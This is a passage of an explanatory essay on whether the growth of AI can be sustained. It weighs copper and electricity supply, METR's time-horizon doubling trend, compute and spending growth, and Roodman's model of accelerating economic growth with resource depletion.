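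Supply could still fall short for a while. *Beyond Critical Minerals Targets* (Menke, Scanziani and Rücker, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that planned mines could leave a copper supply gap of up to 30 percent by 2035, partly because ore grades are declining. The price would then have to rise until some buyers gave up and scrap dealers and mine owners supplied more. The estimate combines depletion with slow construction. Litowitz and colleagues' contrast between a mine that takes two decades and a chip generation that takes two years is about slow construction, and would apply even if the ore were as rich as ever.

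Electricity is a flow, and AI is a larger part of its market. AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024, or about 1.6 percent of the country's generation. The highest projection that Litowitz and colleagues cite for 2028 is 326 terawatt-hours, or 7.2 percent. If that growth of about 50 percent a year continued and generation stayed constant, AI would need all the country's electricity by about 2035.

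Like the 511 years for the copper in the crust, that date is not a forecast, but it shows that electricity use cannot keep growing at this rate for another decade without a huge expansion of the grid. The obstacle is the time needed to build power stations and transmission lines. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2028 electricity would cost about $23 billion, which is small compared with what companies spend on chips.

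More efficient chips may not reduce the demand for power. Jevons observed that better steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Litowitz and colleagues expect the same of AI. A forecast of electricity use that starts from today's demand and subtracts all future efficiency gains will therefore probably be too low.

### The length of tasks

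METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR finds that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Most of the tasks are in software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

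Forecasts that extend this trend have so far been too low. In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, one hour would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026, a quarter of what models achieved. The comparison is rough, because METR now uses a newer and harder set of tasks.

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in late 2028. No known limit lies at 2,000 hours, and a time horizon is not a stock that can be used up. But developers have achieved this growth by rapidly increasing several inputs, shown here with figures from Epoch AI and Litowitz and colleagues. The figure for text is the calculated growth in the amount needed, and the figures for electricity and copper are projections.

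| Series | Yearly growth | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 10 times | Unknown |
| Training compute | 5 times | Flow of chips, power and money |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5 times | Flow of investment |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 times | Flow from chip factories |
| Text needed for training | 2.2 times | Stock of public writing, unless developers replace it |
| US electricity for AI | 1.5 times | Flow from the grid |
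| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | Engineering |
| Copper for data centres | 1.1 times | Stock of ore, and flow from mines |

Training compute grows by a factor of about 5 a year because spending grows by a factor of 3.5 and performance per dollar by 1.49, so the growth depends more on money than on better chips. If a training run costs $1 billion now, the same growth in spending would raise that to about $43 billion in three years and $525 billion in five. Epoch AI thinks the trends can continue through 2030, but they cannot go on much longer without taking up a noticeable share of the world's income.

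Chip production sets an earlier limit. The largest training runs grow twice as fast as the supply of new chips, so their share of all AI computing doubles every year. A run that used 5 percent of the total today would need all of it in a little over four years. Known construction plans also point to slower growth. The largest data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects one with the power of 3.7 million by January 2028, a growth rate of about 2.2 times a year.

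A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, long enough for the time horizon to double seven times, a 128-fold increase. The horizon can still grow this quickly if better methods or longer training make up for the slow construction.

The effect of a slowdown in computing would depend on what caused the past growth, the same difficulty Nordhaus found in Wright's law. For example, growth in training compute could drop from 5 times to 2.5 times a year, in line with the supply of chips.

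| Assumed cause of growth in the horizon | New doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.6 months | Late 2028 |
| Half time, half compute | 4.6 months | Spring 2029 |
| Compute alone | 6.3 months | Early 2030 |

Even in the last row, halving the growth of compute delays the result by less than a year and a half. These dates assume that methods keep improving at the present rate, although researchers need compute to discover better ones. But AI models already do part of that research and could speed it up.

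The trend may become impossible to check before it ends. To time a 2,000-hour task, METR would have to pay a skilled person to work on it for a year, during which the horizon would grow tenfold. A forecast for 2028 therefore needs another measure that researchers can test, such as the value of finished work.

### Economic growth that feeds on itself

If AI helps to produce better AI, growth could accelerate instead of continuing at a steady rate. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied whether the world economy has behaved this way since 10,000 BCE. It roughly has, because output has tended to grow faster as it became larger. In its simplest form the model is

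growth rate = a × (output)^B

When *B* is zero, this is exponential growth. Roodman's projections imply a *B* of about 0.56, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 47 percent and shortens the next doubling time by about a third. The last doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. If doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, then 6, and so on, and output would double infinitely many times within 40 years.

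Roodman added random shocks and simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance that it would never happen was 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. Roodman does not take this literally, and the figure, like the 50-year solar forecast, does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

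The model appears to be at least incomplete. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data, it underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it after 1990. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar forecast by extending two thousand years of population data. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and the population growth rate has fallen by half since its peak in 1968.

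Still, the acceleration follows from fairly standard economics. Suppose that labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1, and output is also 1. If investment adds 1 to each input, all four double and output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and machines and each is twice as productive. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, which adds 4 to each input. The inputs therefore rise from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Older models don't show this acceleration because they are built on the assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate however much a society spends on research.

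Roodman then added natural resources, which sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. At first they speed up growth, and the economic explosion arrives a thousand years earlier. But the explosion depletes the resources, which makes output collapse almost as fast as it grew.

A simple calculation shows why a finite stock must eventually matter in such a model. Suppose resource use is proportional to output, output follows Roodman's curve from 2019 to 2047, and nothing renews the stock.

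| Years the stock would last at 2019 rates of use | When it runs out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 years before the explosion |
| 1,000 | 5 months before |
| 120 million (like the copper in the crust) | 5 seconds before |

Any stock of resources runs out before the explosion, but a large one makes almost no difference to the path before it. The collapse also depends on the assumption that each unit of output keeps using up the same amount of resources. Roodman notes that people might switch to cleaner energy or repair the damage, and he treats the simulation as a sign of instability rather than a prediction of when a collapse would happen. Nordhaus's objection to World3 also applies here.

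Delays would probably interrupt explosive growth before depletion did. Roodman points out that in the model each innovation spreads around the world instantly, while real ones take time to be adopted. On the fitted curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about ten times its 2007 level. A copper deposit discovered today typically wouldn't start producing until the 2040s.
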